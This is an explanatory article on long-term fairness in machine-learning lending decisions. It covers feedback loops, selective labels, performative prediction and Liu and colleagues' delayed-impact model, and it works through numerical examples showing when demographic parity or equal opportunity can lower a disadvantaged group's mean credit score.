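# Fairness When Decisions Change the Population: Delayed Effects, Causal Models and User Departure

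## How do decisions change the people they are applied to?

Researchers in algorithmic fairness, a branch of computer science and statistics, try to define precisely when decisions based on predictions treat groups of people fairly. These decisions include who gets a loan, a job interview or a college place, and where a city sends its police. Most of the early definitions compare groups in one fixed set of records. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, call this static fairness, because these definitions assume that the population and its surroundings stay constant. But lenders and employers make decisions repeatedly, and their decisions this year affect who applies next year, what records those applicants have, and what anyone knows about them.

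### A lender with two groups

Suppose a lender's applicants belong to two groups, A and B. Each applicant has a credit score, and the lender has used past loans to work out the probability of repayment at each score. If a repaid loan earns the lender g and a default costs it c, a loan to someone who repays with probability p earns pg − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when p exceeds c/(g + c). If the probability of repayment rises with the score, the lender can set a cut-off score, lending to everyone above it and refusing everyone below. This rule is called a threshold policy, and the cut-off may differ by group.

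*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 as a case study. Lenders commonly used a cut-off of 620 for prime loans, which corresponded to an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. A lender that breaks even at 82% loses about 4.6 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan (82 divided by 18).

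Twenty invented applicants are enough to show how the usual fairness criteria work.

| Score | Group A: applicants | of whom would repay | Group B: applicants | of whom would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 660 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 620 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 580 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 540 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 10 | 3 |

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, meaning the lender accepts the same share of each group. A single cut-off of 640 doesn't meet this requirement, because the lender accepts five of the ten applicants in group A (50%) and two of the ten in group B (20%). If the lender lowers group B's cut-off to 560, it accepts five applicants there too, and demographic parity holds.

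Equal opportunity requires the lender to accept the same share of borrowers who would repay in each group, a share known as the true positive rate. With the shared cut-off of 640, the lender accepts four of the six such borrowers in group A (67%) and one of the three in group B (33%). Lowering group B's cut-off to 600 adds one more borrower who would repay, which raises group B's rate to 67%.

As long as group A's cut-off stays at 640, the lender can't equalise both the selection rates and the share of good borrowers who get loans. If group B's cut-off is 600, the selection rates are still 50% for group A and 30% for group B. If it is 560, every good borrower in group B gets a loan, while a third of those in group A do not. The lender could meet both criteria by raising group A's cut-off to 680 and leaving group B's at 640, but it would then lend to only two people in each group and turn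 away two thirds of the good borrowers in both.

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Where repayment rates differ between groups, demographic parity also prevents a lender from accepting exactly the people who would repay. In the table, those nine people make up 60% of group A and 30% of group B, and equal opportunity allows a lender to accept only them. On the 2003 scores, a lender kept 92.8% of the maximum profit under equal opportunity and 69.8% under demographic parity.

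But equal opportunity takes the six and the three as given. Group B may have fewer good borrowers because lenders refused its members in earlier years and they never built up a record, but the criterion gives the same result whether or not that is the cause. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this and call their criteria "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of group, prediction and outcome. The criteria don't account for how those statistics arose or how the loans will change them.

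### One applicant, three channels

The applicant in group B with a score of 620 would repay a loan. The lender refuses her under the common cut-off of 640 but lends to her under the equal-opportunity cut-off of 600.

If she gets the loan and repays it, her score rises, and next year she may clear a cut-off that she would otherwise have missed. The applicant next to her in the table, with a score of 660, gets a loan under every one of these rules and defaults, so his score falls. The loan helps some recipients and harms others, but both static criteria count every acceptance alike. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studies a rule's delayed impact, which is the change the rule causes in a group's average score or well-being after the lender applies it.

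An applicant who is refused a loan may try again next year or give up. If many people in group B give up, fewer people from that group will apply next year, and they may differ from this year's applicants. A lender that computes its selection rates only from the people who apply will miss those who gave up.

The refusal also means that the lender never finds out she would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Selective labels are outcomes that the decision maker sees only for the people it accepted. In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. With a cut-off of 640 for everyone, the lender in the table sees seven outcomes out of twenty.

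The lender can check demographic parity from its own files, because that requires only the numbers of applicants and loans in each group. Equal opportunity requires the total number of good borrowers in each group, which the lender doesn't have. One shortcut, described in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), is to treat the people with known outcomes as the whole population. The lender's current rule then always satisfies equal opportunity, whatever the cut-off was, because every known good borrower got a loan and the approval rate for them is 100% in both groups. According to the same paper, most fair classification methods don't correct for this problem.

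Lenders commonly use "reject inference", which fills in the missing outcomes of refused applicants by reweighting or extrapolating from the accepted ones. Its reliability depends on why the lender refused people. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working as a graduate student for a microlending company that wanted to compare a predictive model with its loan officers. The company could look up what happened when the officers had lent and the model would have refused, but it had no outcomes for applicants the officers had refused and the model would have accepted. The officers may also have acted on impressions that nobody wrote down, in which case refused and accepted applicants with the same file differ in ways the file doesn't show.

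Without further assumptions the lender can only state a range. Suppose it considers lowering group B's cut-off from 640 to 560. It would then have five borrowers in group B. It knows about two of them, one of whom defaulted, and it knows nothing about the other three. The number of defaults could be anything from one to four. (In the table it is two, but only the reader can see that column.)

### Five kinds of feedback loop

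A feedback loop is a cycle in which decisions change the people or the data on which later decisions rest. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts these loops by following one decision from start to finish. A person enters the process with some trait that matters, such as the ability to repay. The decision maker records an imperfect measure of that trait, such as a credit score, and a model trained on past cases makes a prediction. The decision follows, and later there is an outcome. The decision can affect who enters, the trait, the measure, the model or the outcome, but not the computation of the prediction itself, so there are five kinds of loop. Pagan and colleagues checked the scheme against 27 papers, and every example fit.

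| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the process next time | A group with low admission rates at a college applies less often |
| Individual | The person's real trait | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions |
| Feature | The recorded measure of the trait | A credit score rises after repayment and falls after default |
| ML model | The data for training the next model | A lender gets repayment data only from its borrowers |
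| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A higher interest rate makes a borrower more likely to default |

All five loops can run at once in lending, and which of them a given model contains depends on what its designers assumed about cause and effect. The individual and feature loops are the easiest to confuse. Someone who opens several credit lines to improve a score changes the measure but not their ability to repay, whereas a student who responds to a published admission rule by learning more becomes more qualified. Pagan and colleagues call both cases adversarial because people are reacting strategically to the rule, even if they mean no harm. They also complain, fairly, that many papers describe an effect on people's qualifications when the intended meaning seems to be only an effect on the observable features.

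In systems theory, a "positive" feedback loop amplifies a disturbance and a "negative" one dampens it. These terms can mislead here because neither refers to whether the result is good for anyone.

For fairness, it is more useful to ask whether a loop changes people or only the data about them, because the remedies differ. Individual and outcome loops change people. For example, a high interest rate can cause a borrower to default. The ML model loop changes only what the decision maker knows. The feature loop falls somewhere between, since a credit score is a record that also determines what its owner can borrow. Better statistics may fix the problem if only the data are wrong, but reweighting records can't undo a default.

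### When only the data change

Predictive policing is the standard example of a feedback loop in data. The software uses past crime records to recommend where to send officers. The officers find crime in the places they visit, and those findings become the next day's records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process as an urn, a standard device in probability theory.

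Ensign and colleagues model police patrols with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Every day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the only officer to the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, one more ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is the system's running estimate of the share of crime in the red neighbourhood. They assume that true crime rates never change and, generously, that an officer who visits a neighbourhood finds crime at the true rate.

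Even so, the estimate goes wrong. If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so the system's estimate does not settle on equal rates. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer in the model eventually goes to the 11% neighbourhood almost every time, with probability one.

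This happens because the 11% neighbourhood's share of the new balls is, on average, always larger than its share of the balls already in the urn, so its share of the urn keeps rising until it reaches 100%. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls, the officer makes half the visits to each neighbourhood, and the 11% neighbourhood gets 11 of every 21 new balls on average, or 52%. Once it has 52% of the urn, it gets more of the visits as well as more crime per visit, and its share of the new balls rises to about 55%. When it has 90% of the urn, it gets nearly 91% of the new balls.

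Because residents call the police whether or not an officer is nearby, their reports reduce the effect, but they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model on past incident records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. They compared the two districts with the most recorded incidents. True rates would have justified sending 56.7% of the police to the top district, but when the simulation used only what officers found, all of the police went there.

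Ensign and colleagues' repair is to discard some of the incidents that officers find. If officers spend 90% of their days in one neighbourhood and 10% in another, the analyst drops 90% of the incidents found in the first and 10% of those found in the second. In the simulations, the estimates then settled around the true rates. The proof and the repair both assume that recorded crime tracks actual crime, although Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this. They demonstrated a mechanism in a model and in simulations, but did not measure what any police force did.

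The repair only partly carries over to lending. It works because the officer has some chance of visiting each neighbourhood on any given day. A lender with a strict cut-off never accepts applicants below it, so it has no repayment records for them, and reweighting its other records cannot fill that gap. The lender would have to extrapolate from the applicants it accepted, or lend to a few people it expects to lose money on.

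### Performative prediction

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues proposed performative prediction, a general framework for models that change the data they are later applied to. Write θ for the parameters of the deployed rule; for the lender, θ is the pair of cut-offs, say 640 for group A and 600 for group B. Write D(θ) for the distribution of applicants, with their scores and repayments, after the lender starts using θ. The static setting assumes a single distribution D whatever the lender does, but here the distribution depends on the rule, so a rule that satisfied demographic parity on the old applicants may not satisfy it on D(θ). *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such predictions can reduce their own accuracy or become self-fulfilling. A prediction of default is self-fulfilling, for example, when the high interest rate charged to cover that risk helps cause the default.

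The obvious response is to retrain. The lender deploys a rule θ₀, collects data from D(θ₀), and fits the rule θ₁ that does best on those data, then deploys θ₁ and repeats the process. If the lender reaches a rule that is already the best fit to the population it produces, retraining no longer changes the rule, and the rule is called performatively stable. Stability means only that the lender has no reason to revise the rule based on the data it generates, so a stable rule could still be very unfair.

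A stable rule may not exist. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if the population responds mildly enough to changes in the model and other conditions hold. Threshold policies make that condition on the population's response harder to meet. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that acting on a cut-off makes D(θ) discontinuous. Lowering a lender's cut-off by one point, for example, gives loans to everyone at that score who would have been refused, so a small change in the rule can cause a large change in the next population.

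D(θ) is deliberately broad. Pagan and colleagues call performative prediction an umbrella term, since any of the five loops could cause the shift from D to D(θ), and the notation does not distinguish between them. It also makes the population depend only on the rule now in force, while a real applicant's score in the third year depends on the loans of the first two. To follow a group from round to round, a model also needs a state that each round of decisions updates, such as the group's average score or its qualification rate (the share of the group that would repay).

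## Can a fair lending rule harm the group it is meant to protect?

A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have. If a fairness criterion leads a lender to make many such loans in one group, that group's average score can fall even though the lender has met the criterion. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues worked out when this happens, using a model of a single round of lending in which the lender chooses its cut-offs, borrowers repay or default, and their scores change. The disadvantaged group in their model is A, whereas in the table of twenty applicants it was B.

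### One round of lending

Write ρ(x) for the probability that an applicant with score x repays, u₊ for the lender's gain on a repaid loan and u₋ for its loss on a default. The lender's average profit on a loan, calculated as before, is

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) − u₋(1 − ρ(x)).

Repayment raises the borrower's score by c₊ points and default lowers it by c₋, so the expected change for a borrower with score x is

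Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) − c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

Let π_A(x) be the share of group A with score x, and τ_A(x) the probability that the lender accepts them. Summing over all scores, the group's mean score changes by

Δμ_A = Σ π_A(x) τ_A(x) Δ(x).

Applicants whom the lender refuses add nothing to this sum. The lender's own total, or utility, is

U = g_A Σ π_A(x) τ_A(x) u(x) + g_B Σ π_B(x) τ_B(x) u(x),

where g_A and g_B are the two groups' shares of all applicants. Group size appears in U but not in Δμ_A, so it can affect group A only by changing which cut-offs the lender prefers. That effect turns out to be large.

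Liu and colleagues say that a policy causes active harm to group A if Δμ_A, the change in the group's mean score, is below zero, stagnation if it is zero and improvement if it is above zero. The policy causes relative harm if A does worse than it would under a lender that maximizes profit with no fairness constraint, even if A's mean score goes up.

The model can also apply outside credit. The score could measure readiness for college, with Δ(x) as the effect of admission on a student's later success, although Liu and colleagues doubt that one number could capture enough about a student. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out that the model is also a case of performative prediction.

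### The outcome curve

Under a threshold policy, the selection rate β, which is the share of the group that the lender accepts, determines the cut-off and therefore Δμ_A. Liu and colleagues call the graph of Δμ_A against β the outcome curve. We can consider only threshold policies here because, if u and Δ both rise with the score, lending to the highest scorers maximizes both the lender's profit and the group's mean score for any given number of loans.

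Suppose the lender already accepts a share β of group A and lowers the cut-off a little. The new borrowers all have the score at the current cut-off, Q(β), so the slope of the curve at that point is Δ(Q(β)). As β grows, Q(β) falls and Δ falls with it, so the slope never rises and the curve is concave. If the best applicants gain from loans on average, the curve rises from zero, levels off and then falls.

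The curve peaks at β*, the best selection rate for the group, where the next borrower would neither gain nor lose on average. It falls back to zero at the harm threshold, β₀, and any higher rate causes active harm. Between these two rates, the curve drops to the height it had at the profit-maximizing rate, and the group suffers relative harm at any rate beyond that point.

The position of the profit-maximizing rate depends on Liu and colleagues' Assumption 1, that Δ(x) is positive whenever u(x) is. With the formulas above, this holds if the lender's loss-to-profit ratio, u₋/u₊, is larger than the borrower's penalty-to-gain ratio, c₋/c₊. They justify the assumption on the grounds that a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when a borrower repays. A profit-maximizing lender accepts only people with positive u(x). Under Assumption 1 these people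 also have positive Δ(x), so no term in the sum for Δμ_A is negative. Profit maximization therefore never causes active harm, although the profit-maximizing rate may be lower than the best rate for the group.

### A worked example

Suppose repayment raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. If the borrower repays with probability ρ, the expected change in score is Δ = 225ρ − 150, so a loan helps the borrower on average when ρ is above 2/3. Suppose also that a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns. The bank's expected profit, in units of the profit on one repaid loan, is u = 5ρ − 4, so the bank breaks even at ρ = 0.8. Borrowers with repayment probabilities between 2/3 and 0.8 would gain on average from loans that lose the bank money on average.

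| Repayment probability | Bank's average profit | Average score change | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +0.75 | +63.75 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −37.5 | 60% | 20% |

A profit-maximizing bank lends to the top 20% of group A and the top 80% of group B. Group A's mean rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points. Lending to the next 20% of group A would add 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5 points, for a total of 12, the peak of the curve. Each further tenth of the group would lower the total by 3.75 points, so it would fall back to 10.5 when the bank accepts 44% of the group and to zero at 72%.

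Under demographic parity, the bank must approve loans at the same rate for both groups. Its profit changes steadily between the rates in this table, so the most profitable rate must be one of them.

| Rate in both groups | Profit per 100 applicants if A is 18% of them | If A is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| 40% | 24.6 | 18.0 |
| 80% | 38.4 | 12.0 |
| 100% | 8.4 | −18.0 |

If A makes up 18% of applicants, the bank accepts 80% of each group, which is past the harm threshold, and A's mean falls by 3 points (12 − 0.4 × 37.5 = −3.0). If A makes up 40%, the bank accepts 40% of each group, and A's mean rises by 12 points, the largest possible gain.

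Equal opportunity requires the bank to lend to the same share of good borrowers, those who would repay, in both groups. Good borrowers make up 0.18 + 0.14 + 0.30 = 0.62 of group A and 0.76 + 0.10 = 0.86 of group B. Lending to B's top 80% reaches 0.76/0.86 = 88.4% of its good borrowers. To match that share in A, the bank must lend to good borrowers who make up 0.884 × 0.62 = 0.548 of the group. The two better bands contain 0.32. The other 0.228 must come from the band where only half repay, so the bank has to lend to 0.456 of the group from that band. In total, it accepts 40% + 45.6%, or about 86%, of group A, and the mean changes by 12 − 0.456 × 37.5, or about −5.1 points.

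When group A makes up 18% of applicants, the bank still earns 36.9 per 100 applicants this way, more than it would by lending less to group B. If A made up 40%, the bank would earn only 8.7 this way. It would earn 21.0 by lending to 40% of A and 47% of B, which gives loans to 52% of the good borrowers in each group. Group A again gets +12.

Group size matters because the fairness criterion ties the two groups' loans together. Between lending rates of 40% and 80%, the bank loses an average of 1.5 on each extra borrower in A and earns 0.75 on each extra borrower in B. Under demographic parity, it keeps raising the common rate as long as 0.75g_B is larger than 1.5g_A, where g_A and g_B are the groups' shares of applicants. This is true while A is less than a third of applicants. The bank therefore over-lends to A when A is small, so that it can keep its profitable loans in B. If A is large,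 the bank instead refuses good borrowers in B to limit its losses in A, and group B's mean gain falls from 51 points under profit maximization to 25.5 under demographic parity and 29.8 under equal opportunity.

For equal opportunity, the switch happens when group A makes up about 27% of applicants. At 30%, the group loses 3 points under demographic parity and gains 12 under equal opportunity. At 18%, the group does worse under equal opportunity than under demographic parity.

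### Too many loans, or too few

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each lead to improvement, stagnation or decline. Demographic parity causes active harm when group A is small enough and accepting its members at the rate most profitable in B would push A past its harm threshold. A parallel result holds for equal opportunity. They also give conditions under which each criterion makes A better off than profit maximization would when A is of intermediate size.

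Demographic parity can harm the protected group, A, where equal opportunity helps it, and the reverse can also happen, so neither rule is safer in general. Equal opportunity is safer in one special case. This case requires that group B's scores have the same distribution as A's but shifted upward, that the probability of repayment rises linearly with the score, and that lending to everyone in A who scores above the group's average would still raise that average. Equal opportunity then raises A's average score whenever demographic parity does, and for some group sizes it raises the average where demographic parity lowers it.

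Equal opportunity can even lead the bank to accept fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. Demographic parity can't do this as long as the unconstrained bank accepts a smaller share of A than of B. In an example modeled on one in the paper's appendix, the bank is the same as before, but 80% of A repay with probability 0.9 and 20% with probability 0.2. In B, 90% repay with probability 0.9 and 10% with probability 0.6. B is better off, but the unconstrained bank, which lends only to people whose repayment probability is 0.9, accepts 94.7% of those who would repay in A and 93.1% in B. The rate is higher in A because only 20% of the people the bank refuses there would have repaid, compared with 60% in B.

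To equalize those rates, the bank can either make unprofitable loans in B or turn away some good prospects in A. If A is 18% of applicants, turning away applicants in A is cheaper. The bank cuts A's selection rate from 80% to about 78.6%, and A's mean gain falls slightly, from 42 points to 41.3, even though the criterion was meant to help A.

A bank can also reach parity by getting stricter with everyone. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a fairness adjustment to a model that predicts default made the predicted default rates of different income groups nearly equal. It did so by raising the rate in every income quartile from under 4% to about 40%, though only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. A lender that used those predictions would immediately refuse many more applicants at every income level.

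### The 2003 credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the model on the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, which come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). The credit bureau TransUnion drew the records in June 2003 and updated them in December 2004. Federal Reserve staff then matched them with demographic information from the Social Security Administration. This matching was unusual because credit records don't include race, and federal law generally stops lenders from asking about it outside mortgage lending.

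The simulation compares Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers, who make up 18% and 82% of the population. Liu and colleagues used the data to estimate each group's distribution of scores and its repayment rate at each score. They counted a borrower as defaulting if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind on any account. As in the worked example, repayment raises a borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150.

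With a loss-to-profit ratio of 4, demographic parity causes active harm to the Black group. Equal opportunity does not, and it changes the group's mean about as much as profit maximization does. With a ratio of 10, no rule causes active harm. The bank then needs a repayment probability of at least 10/11, or 91%, to break even, so it approves fewer white applicants too, and matching their selection rate requires fewer loans to the Black group. The bank also refuses many people who would gain from a loan, which leaves more room for a fairness criterion to help.

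Only the scores and repayment rates in this exercise are real. The loans are simulated, and the 75 and 150 points are round numbers that Liu and colleagues chose. Still, active harm appears with real score distributions and a plausible bank, so it is hard to dismiss as an artefact of odd, invented populations. The code is in the public repository *delayedimpact*.

In *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts*, Jorgensen, Black and colleagues (2022) got worse results from the same data and score changes. They drew 100,000 simulated applicants, about 12% of them Black, and trained four standard machine-learning models to predict repayment instead of calculating ideal cut-offs. They then used two off-the-shelf methods to make each model satisfy a fairness criterion. Without any criterion, the Black group's mean score rose by 6 to 7.5 points under three of the models and didn't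 change under the fourth. Under demographic parity, it fell by 23 to 39 points in all eight combinations of model and method. Under equal opportunity, it fell in seven of the eight, by at most about 17 points. The white group's mean score rose by 38 to 40 points under demographic parity, about the same as without it.

So equal opportunity did harm here, although it looked harmless in the first simulation. One likely reason is that ordinary classifiers are trained to maximize accuracy, which counts a bad loan and a missed good loan as equally bad errors. A lender with that goal accepts anyone more likely than not to repay. But with these score changes, a borrower who repays with probability 0.6 loses 15 points on average, so Assumption 1 fails even before any fairness criterion is applied.

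A follow-up paper, *Not So Fair* (Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues, 2023), added synthetic data, varying the size of the disadvantaged group and how many of its members repaid. Most of the "fair" models still left that group worse off than the ordinary models did. The makeup of the data had little effect, which is hard to reconcile with the importance of group size when a lender calculates its cut-offs exactly. The harm seems fairly robust across methods, but the worked example's switch from harm to benefit may not be.

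### When the lender underestimates a group

The results so far assume that the lender knows everyone's true chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues also consider a lender whose scores are systematically too low for group A. With or without a demographic parity constraint, a profit-maximizing lender then accepts fewer people from A than it would with accurate scores. The same holds under equal opportunity if the lender also underestimates A's true positive rates.

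Underestimating applicants doesn't change whether they would repay, so the same loans would still help them. In the worked example, suppose the bank mistakes half of A's best applicants for people who repay with probability 0.7. Without a fairness criterion, it now lends to 10% of A instead of 20%, and the group's mean score rises by 5.25 points instead of 10.5. Any selection rate between 10% and 58% would now help the group more than the bank's own choice does, compared with 20% to 44% when scores were accurate. A criterion that raises the rate is therefore more likely to help, but it can still raise the rate too much. If A makes up 18% of applicants, demographic parity still has the bank accept 80% of the group, and the mean still falls by 3 points.

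This is a good argument for fairness criteria where lenders underrate a group. In the 2003 data, however, the Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than other borrowers with similar scores, which suggests that the scores overestimated their chance of repaying. The Federal Reserve had no data on differences in employment experience, though. It also found that Black borrowers seemed to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than white borrowers with similar scores, so the terms of the loans may explain some of the extra defaults. Still, a lender can't assume that it underestimates a group's chance of repaying, which is the error that makes the criterion safe.

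### Aiming at the outcome instead

If strict equality would push the lender too far, one option is to penalize the gap between the groups without forbidding it. Liu and colleagues show that, as the penalty grows, the lender's policy moves from the one that maximizes profit to the one that meets the criterion exactly. In the worked example with A at 18%, a mild penalty on the difference in selection rates moves the bank from lending to 20% of A to lending to 40%, the best rate for the group. A stronger penalty raises the rate to 80%, which actively harms the group.

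Their other alternative drops the comparison between groups. The lender maximizes Δμ_A while keeping its profit within δ of the maximum. The solution is again a threshold policy. The lender raises A's selection rate until it reaches the best rate for the group or its profit has fallen by δ, whichever comes first.

When A makes up 18% of applicants in the worked example, lending to 40% of A instead of 20% costs the bank 1.8 per 100 applicants, or 3.5% of its profit of 51. Demographic parity costs it 25% of its profit and leaves A worse off. When A makes up 40% of applicants, the budget approach gives A the same 12 points as the two fairness criteria and takes nothing from B. It costs the bank 10% of its profit, while the fairness criteria cost it roughly half.

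On these numbers the budget approach looks clearly better, but it leaves gaps between the groups that many people would call unfair. The bank accepts 80% of B and 40% of A. It lends to 88% of the applicants in B who would repay and 52% of those in A, because it refuses everyone in the band where half would repay. The people in A who were refused but would have repaid may reasonably object that a policy meant to help their group denied them a loan.

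The lender also has to know Δ(x). *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) identifies this as a strong assumption in Liu and colleagues' work, and offers a learning method that uses observed outcomes instead of a formula. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) considers a lender that can only estimate profit and welfare for each applicant. It ranks applicants by a weighted combination of the two estimates, and shows that the lender's loss from relying on them is bounded by a weighted sum of their errors. The lender still has to define and predict welfare, which is probably the harder part.

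### What the result depends on

The claim that fairness criteria can backfire rests on several simplifications, and some of them favour the profit-maximizing lender.

One assumption is that being refused a loan does not harm the applicant. Liu and colleagues argue that a declined application lowers a credit score only slightly compared with a default, and later simulations often make the same assumption. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), for instance, a rejected applicant's score does not change. But someone who can't borrow may lose a job because they can't buy a car, or may never build a credit history. Liu and colleagues explain how to add such harm to their model, and say that their results hold if profit maximization still doesn't lower the group's mean score.

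In the worked example with A at 18%, that condition fails once a refusal lowers an applicant's score by more than about 13 points, because the profit-maximizing bank refuses 80% of the group. If a refusal lowers the score by more than 22.5 points, the ranking of the two policies reverses and A is better off under demographic parity than under profit maximization, though its mean score falls under both. That threshold is less than a sixth of the drop caused by a default.

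The model also measures a policy's effect only by the group's mean score. Suppose group A has 100 people and the bank accepts 80 of them under demographic parity. On average, 52 repay and gain 75 points each, while 28 default and lose 150 each. The group's mean falls by 3 points, which counts as active harm, although nearly twice as many people gain as lose. Under profit maximization, 18 gain and 2 lose. Whether the first outcome is worse depends on how bad a default is compared with how good a repaid loan is, and the model assumes a default is twice as bad. The model also leaves out what borrowers did with the money. Liu and colleagues list variance and individual outcomes as topics for future work.

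Liu and colleagues also model only a single round of lending. They argue that designers usually know when they will next review a system, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender's choices. But the meaning of a criterion can change over several rounds. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes simulations of the same lending problem over many steps, in which equal true positive rates at every step didn't produce equal rates overall. Suppose the lender lends to 50% of good borrowers in each group in the first year and 80% in the second. If group A has 80 good borrowers in the first year and 20 in the second, it gets 56 loans for 100 good borrowers. If group B has 20 and then 80, it gets 74.

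*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites economic work by Cohen and colleagues in which lending policies also change the demand for loans and who applies. In that work, static fairness constraints can have unintended long-run effects on how credit is distributed.

Δ(x) describes a causal effect, which is why Creager (2019) could redraw models of this kind as causal graphs. The model requires an estimate of how a loan changes the outcome for a person at the cut-off, not just of how people with loans differ from people without them. Field studies of borrowers who only just qualified can test whether such loans help or hurt.

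Assumption 1 matters most because it rules out lenders that profit from bad loans, which guarantees that the unconstrained lender does no active harm. Suppose a bank collects so much in fees and collateral that a default costs it only half of what a repaid loan earns. It then breaks even at a repayment probability of one third and lends to everyone in the worked example. Group A's mean falls by 10.5 points, even though the bank is under no fairness constraint. Because the bank accepts everybody, it already satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity, so imposing either criterion would not change its lending.

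A lender's interests can conflict with its borrowers' even when the lender isn't predatory. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adapts the same lending model and shows that a lender that judges itself by accuracy can do better because its borrowers have become less likely to repay. Refusing someone who is nearly certain to default counts as a correct decision, even if the lender's earlier loan ruined them financially.

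## Does fairness still cost the decision maker once the population responds?

In the worked example with group A at 18% of applicants, demographic parity cost the bank a quarter of its profit. That figure compares two policies on the same applicants in the same year, so it leaves out the effect of this year's loans on later profit. A loan that loses money on average this year may turn the borrower into a profitable customer next year.

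### The trade-off on fixed data

A lending policy can be judged by how much the lender loses and how unfair the policy is. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves one without worsening the other. The Pareto-optimal policies form a frontier, along which the lender can become fairer only by losing more. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) shows that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the policies on this frontier use group-specific cut-offs on the probability of success. Under some measures, such a policy may accept people below a cut-off and refuse better prospects above it. The frontier's position depends on the population, the fairness measure and what each side stands to gain or lose, so better software can help a lender reach the frontier but not get past it.

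Egalitarian unfairness is the gap between the groups' losses, while Rawlsian unfairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the loss of the worse-off group. Suppose each refusal counts as a loss. The unconstrained bank in the worked example refuses 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so egalitarian unfairness is 60 percentage points and Rawlsian unfairness is 80%. If the bank refused 40% of group B instead, egalitarian unfairness would fall to 40 points even though nobody in group A had gained anything, while Rawlsian unfairness would stay at 80%.

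How much utility a decision maker gives up for fairness can depend on how fairness is measured. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) found that a lender using group-specific policies on a German credit dataset could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under a Rawlsian measure, but kept less than 75% when it removed egalitarian unfairness entirely.

### The same policies a year later

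Valdrighi and colleagues investigate whether a policy on this frontier is still a good choice after the lender has used it. They give fairness a weight λ between 0 and 1 and choose the cut-offs θ that minimize

(1 − λ)L(θ) + λF(θ),

where L is the lender's loss and F is unfairness, both measured on the current applicants. A weight of zero ignores fairness. Each weight produces a policy on the frontier, and the people involved agree on one of them.

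The lender then makes its decisions, and scores change much as they do in Liu and colleagues' model. The next year, the lender applies the same cut-offs to the new scores. Each policy produces its own population, so each has its own loss and unfairness after deployment. A higher weight μ dominates a lower weight λ if, after deployment, neither its loss nor its unfairness is higher and at least one is lower.

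The bank in the worked example breaks even on borrowers who repay with probability 0.8. Suppose an applicant in group A repays with probability 0.79, so lending to her loses 0.05 on average. If she repays, her probability rises to, say, 0.9, and next year's loan earns the bank 0.5 on average. If she defaults, the bank refuses her next year and earns nothing. If the bank refuses her now, her score stays the same and the bank refuses her again next year. Lending to her now therefore adds 0.79 × 0.5, or about 0.4, to next year's expected profit.

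The main theorem generalizes this example. Suppose that disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point will, on average, cost the lender less later if it accepts them now than if it refuses them. Then, under Rawlsian fairness, there is a positive threshold such that every fairness weight below it, including zero, is dominated by a fairer one. A Rawlsian weight lowers the disadvantaged group's cut-off and never raises anyone's. The first people it admits are just below the break-even point, so they cost the lender almost nothing now. If the lender's loss counts only the loans it makes, the theorem's condition holds whenever repaying one loan makes a borrower more likely to repay the next.

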